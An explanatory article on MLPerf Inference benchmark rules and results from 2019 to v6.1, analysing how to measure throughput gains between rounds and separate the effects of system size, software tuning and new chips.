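# Throughput gains from round to round in MLPerf Inference results

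## What an MLPerf Inference result measures

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark suite that measures how fast computer systems run trained AI models. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer or the label on a photograph. Training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from data, has its own suite, MLPerf Training. The industry consortium MLCommons runs both. Companies that make, sell or rent out computing hardware run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, which MLCommons publishes all at once. Each publication is called a round and has a version number.

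MLPerf Inference was created because buyers could hardly compare vendors' claims about their inference chips. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 100 companies were then working on such chips, against about 20 on training chips, and that a dozen or so software frameworks ran on them. Each vendor could pick its own model, data and trade-off between speed and accuracy. Even ResNet-50, the image classifier that vendors most often used for speed claims, existed in several subtly different versions. More than 200 engineers and practitioners from over 30 organisations therefore agreed on common models and rules. The first round drew 14 organisations and 595 valid results. The most recent, v6.1, drew a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

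| Year | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | v0.5 (November) |
| 2020 | – | v0.7 (October) |
| 2021 | v1.0 (April) | v1.1 (September) |
| 2022 | v2.0 (April) | v2.1 (September) |
| 2023 | v3.0 (April) | v3.1 (September) |
| 2024 | v4.0 (March) | v4.1 (August) |
| 2025 | v5.0 (April) | v5.1 (September) |
| 2026 | v6.0 (April) | v6.1 (September) |

MLCommons aims for two rounds a year, but the gaps between rounds have ranged from five to eleven months, so the gain from one round to the next is not a half-yearly rate. Version numbers are also easy to confuse across suites. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes the Training v6.1 results, which came out in November 2026, two months after those for Inference v6.1. Results for MLPerf Endpoints, a separate and newer benchmark of deployed services, came out the same day as the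 Training results.

### How a run works

Each test consists of a model, a dataset and an accuracy target. In the Llama 2 70B test, for example, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters answers questions from a set of 24,576. MLCommons fixes the dataset and provides a script that checks accuracy and a program that sends the queries, called the load generator. The submitter supplies the machine and the software that runs the model on it.

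First, the load generator has the system load data into memory, which is not timed. Once the system signals that it is ready, the load generator sends requests in a set pattern and records when each answer comes back. It then computes the statistics and determines whether the run was valid. Every submission requires runs in two modes. In accuracy mode, the system processes the whole dataset and a script scores the answers. In performance mode, the system processes only enough requests for a stable timing, and the load generator discards most of the answers. A submitter could in principle return junk in performance mode, so an audit test logs a random sample of those answers and compares them with the ones from accuracy mode.

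Entries must meet a minimum accuracy, which for most tests in the first round was 99% of the reference model's accuracy. The reference model computes with 32-bit numbers. ResNet-50 scores 76.46% at that precision, so a valid entry had to reach about 75.70%. Submitters have good reason to use up this margin, because arithmetic with shorter numbers is faster and accuracy above the minimum doesn't improve the result. For Llama 2 70B, MLCommons scores the overlap between the model's answers and reference texts, with minimums at 99% and 99.9% of the reference score. It also requires the average answer length to be within 10% of 294.45 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). Without this rule, a submitter might gain speed by changing the length of the answers.

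Within these bounds, the permitted techniques that Reddi and colleagues list include reordering queries, merging operations and using lower-precision number formats. Submitters may not retrain the model or prune parts of it. They also may not cache results, and the test datasets are small enough that a large system could store every answer. Real services do depend on caching. For example, "I love you" is among the most frequent requests to Google Translate, which does not translate the phrase again each time.

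### Scenarios and latency limits

A machine's score on the same model can vary greatly depending on how requests arrive. MLPerf calls each arrival pattern a scenario, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* results page gives the metric for each.

In the offline scenario, the load generator sends all the requests at once and sets no limit on delay. The system can process them in any order and in any grouping, as a company might when sorting a photo archive overnight. The score is throughput, the work completed per second.

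In the single-stream scenario, the load generator sends one request, waits for the answer and then sends the next. The score is the time within which 90% of requests finish, so lower is better. In v6.0, NVIDIA reported 21 seconds for one clip from the video generator Wan 2.2. Multi-stream works the same way, but with eight samples per request and a 99% threshold. Before v2.0, the multi-stream score was the number of streams a system could sustain, so older scores are in a different unit.

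The server scenario imitates traffic to a public website. Requests arrive at random times at a set average rate (a Poisson process), and the score is the highest throughput at which the system meets MLPerf's limit on latency, or response delay. The interactive scenario is the same but with tighter limits. For language models, both scores are in tokens per second, because answers vary too much in length for a count of requests to be a useful measure.

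These models have two latency limits. Time to first token is the wait before an answer begins, and time per output token is the average time for each token after that. MLCommons set the Llama 2 70B server limit at 200 milliseconds per output token, roughly 240 words a minute, to match human reading speed. That looked slow by late 2024, and after studying user surveys and data from services such as ChatGPT, MLCommons added the interactive scenario, with a limit of 40 milliseconds. MLCommons also set the limits for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The last column below is one second divided by the time per output token.

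| Test | Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token | Minimum tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Server | 2 s | 200 ms | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Interactive | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 6 s | 175 ms | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Interactive | 4.5 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 66.7 |
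| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2 s | 15 ms | 66.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's interactive scenario requires a token rate a little over five times that of its server scenario. The rate required in each scenario depends on the model. For example, the interactive scenario for Llama 3.1 405B requires the same token rate as the server scenario for DeepSeek-R1.

All of these are 99th-percentile limits, so one slow answer in a hundred is tolerable. Measuring such a rare event precisely takes many requests. Reddi and colleagues used the pollster's formula N = z²p(1 − p)/m², where p is the percentile, m the margin of error and z the value for the chosen confidence. With p = 0.99, m = 0.0005 and 99% confidence (z ≈ 2.576), N is 262,742, which they rounded up to 270,336. Running that many requests on a large reasoning model would be demanding, and the minimum for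 DeepSeek-R1 interactive is 4,388. At that minimum, the slowest 44 or so requests determine the 99th percentile.

Because the latency limit is fixed, a faster response often appears in the results as higher throughput. A chip generates text in steps, and each step produces one token for every answer in the current batch. Part of the step, chiefly reading the model's weights from memory, takes about the same time however many answers share it. Bigger batches therefore produce more tokens per second in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. When engineers shorten the step, they could keep the batch size the same and give users faster answers, but the results table has no column for response time. They get a better result by admitting more requests until the delay is back at the limit.

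The same improvement can raise throughput by very different ratios in different scenarios, as a simplified model shows. Suppose each step takes a fixed time *a* plus a time *b* for every answer in the batch. Under a limit *L* on time per token, the largest batch is (*L* − *a*)/*b*, and throughput is that batch divided by *L*. Now suppose better software cuts *a* from 10 milliseconds to 7.5. At the DeepSeek-R1 interactive limit of 15 milliseconds, the time left for the batch grows from 5 to 7.5 milliseconds, and throughput rises by half. At the server limit of 80 milliseconds, it grows from 70 to 72.5 milliseconds, and throughput rises by less than 4%. Offline, where the batch can be very large, the gain is close to nothing. The model leaves out prompt processing and bursts of traffic, which real systems must also handle.

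The throughput lost to a latency limit also varies by model and by system. Reddi and colleagues found that all 11 systems they compared from the first round had lower throughput in the server scenario than in the offline scenario. The loss was 39–55% for translation and 3–35% for ResNet-50. They advised looking at both scenarios, because an offline comparison is of little relevance to a service that must answer quickly.

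### Divisions and availability

In the closed division, every submitter must run a model equivalent to the reference model, with the same data and accuracy target. The open division allows a different or retrained model and other accuracy targets, as long as the task is the same and the submitter documents the changes. Open results generally cannot be compared with closed results or with one another. Readers cannot tell from the "open" label alone how far an entry departs from the closed rules. In v5.1, for example, AMD entered its MI355X chip in the open division but stated that the entry met all the closed rules.

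A second label describes the system's availability. Under the submission rules that MLCommons applies to all its suites, an available system must have a price (on request is enough) and at least one outside customer by the submission date, and other customers must be able to buy or rent it on reasonable terms. A preview system will meet those conditions by the next round or within 140 days, whichever is later. Its submitter must then enter it again and match the earlier performance, allowing for noise, or MLCommons marks the preview result invalid. All other systems belong to a third category, "research, development or internal". A chip can therefore first appear in the tables months before customers can use it.

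### Review by competitors

Each submitter must review at least one other entry. During the review, all submitters can inspect all the code, but the public cannot. Objections must cite the offending lines and the rule at issue. A committee of the submitters and the working-group chairs seeks what the rules call "grudging consensus", and if that fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation. Members may vote on their own entries. MLCommons defends this as a balance of interests because members' competitors sit on the same committee.

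In the first round, reviewers and automatic checks found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed results, and 166 of those results were published. Rivals have the skill and motive to find rule violations, so they make better auditors than most outsiders would. They have less motive to object to a practice they all share, such as tuning hard for the test. The committee's deliberations are confidential. It may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2%, so very small differences between entries deserve little weight. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates results after publication and keeps a change log.

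### Reading a row

Each row in the results table lists the submitter, the system, the software, the type and number of processors and accelerators (the chips that do most of the computation), and a score for each test and scenario entered. There is no overall score. Submitters may enter as few tests as they like, and Reddi and colleagues argued that any weighting of the tests, such as translation against vision, would be subjective. Each company can therefore advertise the rows that suit it. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) noted that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots in v6.0 with different configurations, models and scenarios.

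The results also omit prices, which The Next Platform criticised at v2.0 because businesses buy on price and power as well as speed. One reason may be that the availability rules allow systems whose makers quote prices only on request, so many listed systems may have no public price. Power figures have been optional since v1.0 and cover the whole system, as AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* explained.

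MLPerf does not score individual chips either. Readers and vendors derive per-chip throughput by dividing a system's throughput by its number of accelerators. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow such comparisons if the basis is clear, but nobody may present a derived figure as an official result. The guidelines also require anyone comparing results to disclose differences in chip count, and NVIDIA's v6.0 figures show why that matters. Its largest DeepSeek-R1 entry joined four racks of the GB300 NVL72 system, with 288 chips, and reached 2,494,310 tokens per second offline, or about 8,660 per chip. NVIDIA's per-chip figure for the GB300 NVL72 in the same test and round is 9,821. In the server scenario the gap is wider, at about 5,400 against 8,064. Some of the difference may come from the network between the racks and some from tuning, but the per-chip figures don't show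 how much comes from each.

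## How much results have improved since 2019

The usual measure of improvement is the round-over-round gain, which is the later round's result divided by the earlier round's for the same test and scenario. A system that goes from 100 to 150 tokens per second has a gain of 1.5, which may appear in a press release as "1.5x" or 50%. Single-stream results are times, so the gain is the earlier time divided by the later one, and cutting a request from 21 seconds to 14 is also a gain of 1.5.

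Choosing which two results to divide is difficult because each round has many for each popular test. In v5.1, 24 organisations submitted results for Llama 2 70B, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Vendors and MLCommons calculate the gain in four ways, and each measures something different.

| Version | Result taken from each round | Question it answers |
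|---|---|---|
| Best system | The highest score by a system of any size | How much work can the most powerful machine entered do? |
| Median submission | The middle score when all entries are ranked | How fast is a typical entry? |
| Per chip | A system's score divided by its number of accelerators | How much work does a buyer get from each accelerator? |
| Per watt | A system's score divided by the power it draws | How much work does a fixed supply of electricity allow? |

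The gain in the best system's score grows whenever somebody joins more chips together, even if the chips are no faster. A single giant entry barely affects the median, but the median depends heavily on who takes part. If three systems score 10, 10 and 20 in one round and return unchanged in the next, alongside five new entries that score 30 each, the median triples although no old score has improved. Something like this can happen when a chipmaker recruits partners. Principled Technologies, a testing firm that AMD commissioned, found that five partner entries using AMD's MI355X chip in v6.0 all came within 3.5% of AMD's own results. Each extra partner therefore adds a near-copy of a score already in the table, and the median moves towards the scores of the chip with the most partners.

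Per-chip throughput removes the effect of system size, but the amount of silicon in a "chip" varies. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* points out that the MI355X is a package of several smaller pieces of silicon. A maker can raise its per-chip throughput by putting more silicon in the package. Per-chip throughput is also not meaningful for systems that mix accelerators. In v5.1, one submitter spread the work over different types of accelerator for the first time, and dividing that score by the chip count gives an average across the types, not the throughput of any one of them.

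There is very little data on the per-watt gain, which would matter most to an operator with no spare electricity. insideHPC lists only two power submissions in v5.1, one from Lenovo for a data centre system and one from GATEOverflow for an edge system (a smaller machine outside a data centre). Those two results cannot show a trend. For v6.0, NVIDIA advertised up to 2.7 times the tokens from the same racks "and power footprint". The per-watt gain is the same size only if the racks drew the same power in both rounds, and software that keeps chips busier can raise the draw. Koparkar gives a per-watt gain of more than 10 times for NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system, but that figure compares two hardware generations on MLPerf Endpoints, so it does not belong in a series of Inference rounds.

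### Llama 2 70B since 2024

Three older tests cover the years before 2024. ResNet-50 was in the first round, the language model BERT joined in v0.7, and the text generator GPT-J joined in v3.1. ResNet-50 drew the most entries until Llama 2 70B overtook it in v5.0. Llama 2 70B joined in v4.0, in March 2024, and was still in use in v6.1. It has the longest series of results for a large language model but covers only the last two and a half of the benchmark's seven years.

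| Interval | Version of the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| v4.0 to v5.0 (12 months) | Median submission | 2 |
| v4.0 to v5.0 (12 months) | Best system | 3.3 |
| v5.0 to v5.1 (5 months) | Best system | up to 1.5, in some scenarios |
| v5.1 to v6.0 (7 months) | Largest AMD MI355X system, offline | 1.61 |
| v5.1 to v6.0 (7 months) | The same two systems, per chip | 1.18 |

The first two rows come from MLCommons's announcement of v5.0. The best score grew 3.3 times in a year while the median doubled, so the leader's advantage over a typical entry widened by about 65% (3.3 divided by 2). This would be expected if a few companies enter the newest chips first while most submitters run what they already own. The median is the better guide to ordinary systems, but its doubling also calls for some caution, because submissions to the test grew 2.5 times over the same year and most v5.0 entries therefore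 had no counterpart in v4.0.

The third row comes from MLCommons's announcement of v5.1, which compared the best systems with the best of v5.0 "just six months ago". The rounds were actually 160 days apart, from 2 April to 9 September 2025. A 1.5-fold gain compounds to 2.25-fold a year if it takes six months, and to about 2.5-fold if it takes 160 days. Both rates are below the previous year's 3.3-fold gain. Even the lower rate probably overstates the typical pace, because 1.5-fold was the largest gain in any scenario. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.5 suggests that the best Llama 2 70B result grew at most about fivefold between March 2024 and September 2025.

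The last two rows are ratios of AMD's published scores for its largest systems, so they are weak evidence about the best result from any company. The Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz (2026) reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that AMD's platform was faster than NVIDIA's GB200 on Llama 2 70B in that round, but a comparison within one round can't be used to calculate a gain between rounds.

All of these comparisons also assume that the test stayed the same. Principled Technologies warns that the test harness, the software that runs the benchmark on a system, may differ between rounds. Such a difference could account for part of a small gain.

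Single-stream results would show whether individual answers arrive sooner, which throughput gains don't. They would also be harder to inflate by adding hardware, because a second rack doesn't speed up a single request unless the system can split that request across both racks. Among the newer generative tests, the video generator Wan 2.2 has a single-stream scenario. It began in v6.0, where NVIDIA's time was the 21 seconds used in the example above, so v6.1 is the first round that allows a comparison.

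### Separating scale from speed

The best system's throughput can rise sharply between rounds without any change in the chips, as NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 results show. Its top result in v5.1 came from one GB300 NVL72 rack with 72 chips. NVIDIA reports offline throughput of 5,842 tokens per second per chip, or about 420,600 for the rack. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* gives the total as 420,569, although its chart labels the unit as samples. In v6.0, NVIDIA's largest entry used four of these racks, with 288 chips in total, and reached 2,494,310 tokens per second.

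The record therefore rose by a factor of 5.93. The number of chips rose by a factor of 4, and throughput per chip by a factor of 1.48:

5.93 = 4 × 1.48

These factors multiply, so no single percentage of the extra tokens can be attributed to speed. If three racks at the old speed joined the v5.1 rack and all four then became faster, speed would account for 39% of the added throughput. If the first rack became faster before three equally fast racks joined it, speed would account for only 10%. The end result and the two factors are the same in either order, so the factors are the figures to report.

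In v6.0, the four-rack entry's per-chip throughput was 88% of that of NVIDIA's single-rack GB300 NVL72 in the offline scenario and 67% in the server scenario. This ratio is the scaling efficiency, the share of per-chip throughput that a system keeps as it grows.

| DeepSeek-R1, v5.1 to v6.0 | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's best rack in v5.1, 72 chips (tokens per second) | 420,569 | about 209,300 |
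| NVIDIA's four racks in v6.0, 288 chips (tokens per second) | 2,494,310 | 1,555,110 |
| **Gain in system throughput** | **5.93** | **7.43** |
| Gain in number of chips | 4 | 4 |
| Gain in per-chip throughput, one rack to four racks | 1.48 | 1.86 |
| Gain in per-chip throughput, one rack to one rack | 1.68 | 2.77 |

For the server scenario, a writer could accurately report a gain of 7.4, 1.9 or 2.8 from the same company, chip, test and pair of rounds. The 7.4 figure reflects how much larger NVIDIA's flagship system became. The 2.8 figure comes closest to measuring the change in performance per chip, and since the chip model was the same in both rounds, software may explain that change.

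Adding racks takes little engineering work in the offline scenario. The requests are independent, so an operator can put a copy of the model on every rack and divide the requests among them. The main expense is the racks themselves. The server scenario is harder because every rack also has to stay within the latency limits, which may be why the four racks lost a third of their per-chip throughput there. Such losses are not permanent. For v6.1, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a scaling efficiency of 99% for a 288-chip entry on four GB300 racks. Better scaling is a real improvement for anyone who runs a large cluster, but a rise from 88% to 99% would add only an eighth to a system's score, much less than quadrupling the number of racks would.

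In v6.1, a larger system took the lead on DeepSeek-R1. HardverFokusz reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first in both the offline and server scenarios. The cluster probably belonged to one of AMD's partners, because Mathews, in *Posts by Neha Mathews*, credits partners with record results and describes AMD's own multi-server entry as a 72-chip system on a different test. With 1.78 times as many chips as NVIDIA's four racks, the cluster could have beaten NVIDIA's v6.0 offline record with chips little more than half as fast. That would have required 4,872 tokens per second from each chip, which is less than the GB300 managed in its debut a year earlier. The true figure may well be higher, particularly if NVIDIA's own large entry had improved by v6.1.

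AMD's results on Llama 2 70B show the same growth in smaller steps. In v5.0, AMD promoted an entry by MangoBoost as the first from any of its partners to use several servers of AMD chips. In v5.1, AMD (2025) entered the MI355X on one, four and eight servers, with eight chips in each. Wccftech's chart lists the scores under "Open Division", though AMD said these entries met all the closed division's rules. For v6.0, Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark* gives the result for 87 chips.

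| Round | MI355X chips | Offline tokens per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.1 | 8 | 93,045 | 11,631 |
| v5.1 | 32 | 350,820 | 10,963 |
| v5.1 | 64 | 648,248 | 10,129 |
| v6.0 | 87 | 1,042,110 | 11,978 |

The largest system's throughput rose by a factor of 1.61 from v5.1 to v6.0, with 1.36 times as many chips and 1.18 times the throughput per chip. Much of the per-chip gain seems to come from better scaling. In v5.1, the 64-chip system kept 87% of a single server's per-chip throughput, and the v6.0 system's per-chip throughput is only 3% higher than that v5.1 server's. In the server scenario, Principled Technologies calculated that each of the eleven servers in v6.0 averaged 92% of what one server achieved alone. AMD's own figures give the same result, since the cluster's 1,016,380 tokens per second is about 92,400 per server, compared with about 100,300 for a server on its own.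 The cluster evidently used only 87 of the 88 chips that eleven full servers would hold, so its efficiency per chip was slightly better, at 93%.

AMD emphasized that its 87-chip system passed a million tokens per second. Per chip, the system was slower than NVIDIA's best results from the previous round in the offline scenario (11,978 against 12,934 tokens per second) and the server scenario (11,683 against 12,701). It was faster only in the interactive scenario (9,029 against 7,856). The system totals alone would suggest a large advance in all three scenarios.

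### Chaining gains across tests

Llama 2 70B goes back only to 2024, and its tokens cannot be compared with ResNet-50's images. A trend from 2019 to today's language models therefore has to join several tests. Statisticians have the same problem with price indices, because products disappear from the shops, and they solve it by multiplying ratios. The same method would work here:

total gain = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ

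Each *g* is the gain between two successive rounds on a test that was in both. The units cancel, so one chain can combine tests measured in images with tests measured in tokens. A chain could use ResNet-50 from v0.5 to v0.7, BERT from v0.7 to v3.1, GPT-J from v3.1 to v4.0 and Llama 2 70B after that. Each switch happens in a round that included both tests, so no interval is missing. But Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-J in v5.1, so a chain that switched directly between those two would be missing the gain from v5.0 to v5.1, and a third test would have to supply it.

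The chain rests on the assumption that, in each interval, the chosen test improved about as much as the others would have. Recent rounds give little support for this. Between v5.1 and v6.0, NVIDIA's per-chip gains on the GB300 ranged from 1.21 times for Llama 3.1 405B offline to 2.77 times for DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario. If an analyst extends the fivefold gain on Llama 2 70B up to v5.1 with the smaller of these gains, the total is 6 times. With the larger it is nearly 14 times, and with the 288-chip server result it is 37 times. The first two totals also mix a gain for whole systems with a gain per chip, an easy mistake that is hard to spot in a finished chart.

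Averaging over all the tests that two rounds share would make the chain less arbitrary. The geometric mean suits ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. The geometric mean of the four GB300 gains that NVIDIA published on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B is 1.71. Weighting every test equally is still a subjective choice.

Multiplying headline figures across rounds is worse, because most are maxima. MLCommons's "as much as 50%" for v5.1, NVIDIA's 2.77x for v6.0 and NVIDIA's "up to 1.6x" for v6.1 multiply to a 6.6-fold gain in less than a year and a half. Each maximum may come from a different test, so possibly no test improved by nearly that much.

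A subtler bias comes from switching to new tests as they appear. Engineers probably find the easiest improvements soon after a test arrives. If so, a chain that always moves to the newest test combines each test's period of fastest growth, and its total will be too high. The v6.0 results are consistent with this, since DeepSeek-R1, in its second round, gained more in both scenarios than Llama 3.1 405B, in its third. But two tests are too few to establish a pattern, and the models differ in design as well as in age.

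## Separating software gains from hardware gains

A matched pair is two results from different rounds with the same chip, number of chips, test and scenario. The gain between them therefore doesn't come from newer or additional chips. Most of it usually comes from the serving stack, which is all the software between a request and the chip, though a few other things can also change between rounds.

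The best-documented pairs are for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, which first appeared in v5.1. After v6.0, NVIDIA published these figures, in tokens per second per chip:

| Test | Scenario | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

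NVIDIA promoted the 2.77x gain, which is well above the geometric mean of about 1.7x. On both models, throughput improved more in the server scenario than in the offline scenario. From v5.1 to v6.0, the rack's server throughput rose from 50% to 82% of its offline throughput on DeepSeek-R1, and from 76% to 96% on Llama 3.1 405B. Much of the server improvement therefore came from losing less throughput to the latency limits.

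NVIDIA attributes the 2.77-fold gain to "software optimizations alone", but NVIDIA made the v5.1 entry and the cloud company Nebius made the v6.0 one. Nebius's *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* describes continual tuning across the company's whole infrastructure, which covers more than the inference software. Cooling, networking and power settings may all have differed. In v6.1, NVIDIA's four-rack entry reached 7,042 tokens per second per chip in the same scenario, 13% less than Nebius reached on one rack five months earlier. NVIDIA reports almost no loss from joining the four racks. If that also holds for the server scenario, Nebius's tuning or equipment probably accounts for part of the 2.77-fold gain.

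### The next round

For v6.1, NVIDIA claims software gains of "up to 1.6x" over v6.0 but doesn't name the test or scenario. Comparisons using NVIDIA's table of v6.1 results show smaller gains. On DeepSeek-R1, the 288-chip GB300 system's throughput was 1.30 times its v6.0 level in the server scenario and 1.08 times offline. On GPT-OSS 120B, the best results on NVIDIA hardware rose by 14% offline and 6% in the server scenario, but fell by 1% in the interactive scenario. The GPT-OSS comparisons assume that the v6.0 results also came from 72-chip racks.

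When two results come from different hardware, a hardware gain can easily be mistaken for a software gain. On the video generator Wan 2.2, NVIDIA's single-stream time fell from 21 seconds in v6.0 to 5.8 seconds in v6.1, a 3.6-fold speedup, but the v6.1 result came from a GB300 rack with 72 chips. A server with eight B300 chips, which belong to the same generation, still took 18 seconds in v6.1. Most of the improvement probably came from spreading one video across many more chips.

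The v6.1 results also show that annualizing the 2.77-fold gain from v5.1 to v6.0 would have overestimated later throughput. NVIDIA described the interval between those rounds as six months, and a 2.77-fold gain every six months compounds to 7.7-fold a year. (The interval was closer to seven months, which gives about 6.2-fold.) At the 7.7-fold rate, the GB300 would have reached roughly 22,400 tokens per second per chip by v6.1, a year after v5.1. NVIDIA's table lists it at 7,042, and the next generation of chip, Vera Rubin, at only 16,332.

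The projection fails because it starts from a debut result. Both the chip and the DeepSeek-R1 test were new in v5.1, so engineers had little time to tune for either. CoreWeave, a cloud company that enters MLPerf rounds, says its early inference figures on the GB200 NVL72 improved substantially over the following months as it tuned scheduling, networking and software. Once engineers have made the easy improvements, the same effort yields less. Llama 3.1 405B was already in its second round in v5.1, so its gains of 1.52 and 1.21 are probably a better guide to the later pace, though they also start from the chip's debut.

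### How the software became faster

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The model answers a request in two phases. It processes the whole prompt at once in the first phase, called prefill, and generates the answer one token at a time in the second, called decode. In both phases, every layer performs attention, which uses information from earlier tokens, and then sends the data to the chosen experts.

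NVIDIA credits two changes for the server and offline gains on this model, one of which is the use of fewer, faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on the chip. It typically writes its result to memory, and the next kernel has to read it back. Engineers can fuse the two kernels into one, which keeps the intermediate result on the chip and avoids the overhead of starting a second kernel.

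The other change balances attention work better across the chips. Each chip handles attention for its own share of the requests (attention data parallelism), while the experts are spread over all the chips. The chips therefore have to exchange data at every layer and wait for the slowest, so if one receives several long prompts at once, the rest sit idle. NVIDIA already had a method for distributing prompts more evenly in v5.1, and improved it for v6.0. This may be why the server scenario gained most, since a delayed prompt also delays the first token, which matters only where there is a latency limit. NVIDIA doesn't report how much either change contributed.

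Shorter number formats greatly increase speed but can account for little of the gain between these two rounds. DeepSeek-R1's weights come as 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA converted most of them to NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, which roughly halves the data a chip must read and lets it use faster arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA also cut the stored attention data from 16 bits to 8. But it had made both changes by v5.1, so the debut result already included the benefit.

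NVIDIA links another group of techniques to DeepSeek-R1's interactive scenario, which was new in v6.0. The scenario allows only 15 milliseconds per token, so batches have to be small, and a chip spends most of each step reading weights from memory.

- **Wide expert parallelism** spreads the experts over more chips. A chip that holds half as many experts has about half as many expert weights to read in each step, at the price of more traffic between chips.
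- **Multi-token prediction** uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The system guesses up to three further tokens and checks them all in one pass. If all three are right, one reading of the weights produces four tokens instead of one. The system discards wrong guesses.
- **Disaggregated serving** runs prefill and decode on separate chips. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode needs quick, regular steps, and a long prompt can hold up other users' answers if both share a chip. Engineers can also choose the number of chips and the way of dividing the model separately for each phase.
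- **Cache-aware routing** estimates how much computation a request would need on each group of chips before deciding where to send it.

These techniques raised a separate result in a scenario that first appeared in v6.0, so they don't explain the 2.77x gain. StorageReview merged the two groups of techniques and listed disaggregated serving among the sources of that gain.

The v5.1 round comes closest to measuring the effect of disaggregated serving. In the interactive scenario for Llama 3.1 405B, a 72-chip GB200 rack with disaggregated serving had nearly 1.5 times the per-chip throughput of an eight-chip B200 server without it. NVIDIA says disaggregated serving "contributed significantly" to the difference, but the rack also has fast links among all 72 chips, which may account for part of it.

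### Software gains in energy use

Some software improvements reduce power use and leave throughput about the same, so comparing throughput within a matched pair misses them. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,841 energy measurements from 60 systems, ranging from microcontrollers to data centres. Comparisons of entries on similar hardware, made to isolate the effect of software, showed energy efficiency gains of up to 28% for a loss of less than 1% in performance. A throughput table would show only the small loss.

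The reverse comparison was between successive versions of a specialised AI chip with similar software. Performance levelled off at about 1.5 times that of the first version, but efficiency reached 4 times the first version's. If both figures refer to the same two versions, power must have fallen by a little over 60%. Throughput alone would suggest that the hardware had nearly stopped improving.

These isolated effects are much smaller than the overall trend in the same study, in which data centre efficiency on GPT-J and Llama 2 rose more than 100-fold in about a year. That trend combines new chips, new software and changes in who submitted. The largest effect the study isolates for a single technique is a gain of up to 70%, from more aggressive use of short number formats.

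Power settings also complicate matched pairs. Tschand and colleagues note that submitters may keep a system's default settings or configure it for performance or energy efficiency. A submitter who switches from the default to the performance setting can raise throughput on the same chips without improving the software.

### Comparing chips within one round

Comparing two chips within a single round holds the software roughly constant. In v5.1, the GB300 had 45% higher per-chip throughput than the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario and 25% higher in the server scenario. Its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 50% higher, so the offline gain was close to the full difference in peak speed.

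Lambda, another cloud company, made a similar comparison in v6.0. Its four GB300 chips were 1.29 times as fast as four B200 chips on GPT-OSS 120B offline and 1.22 times as fast in the server scenario. Lambda calls the difference "pure hardware" because the inference engine and number formats were the same. But nobody had entered a four-chip B200 system, so Lambda halved the best eight-chip result, which assumes that throughput doubles from four chips to eight. If coordination slowed the eight-chip system, the estimate for four B200 chips is too low and the GB300's real advantage is smaller.

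The v6.1 results allow more comparisons. The ratios below are per chip.

| Test | Scenario | GB300 over GB200 | Vera Rubin over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 1.29 | 1.75 (72 chips against 288) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 1.27 | 2.32 (72 chips against 288) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.08 | 2.51 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Offline | 1.31 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 1.29 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 1.07 | – |
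| Qwen3-VL 235B | Offline | – | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Server | – | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Interactive | – | 3.74 |

The GPT-OSS 120B ratios are the cleanest for the GB300, because the same company entered both racks in each scenario (CoreWeave for offline and server, NVIDIA for interactive). The GB300's advantage almost disappears in the interactive scenario, whereas Vera Rubin's grows, possibly because of memory speed. The improvements that NVIDIA lists for the GB300 are in arithmetic and memory capacity, which help most with large batches. Small batches depend mainly on memory speed, and Vera Rubin also reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as the GB200, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source inference engine project.

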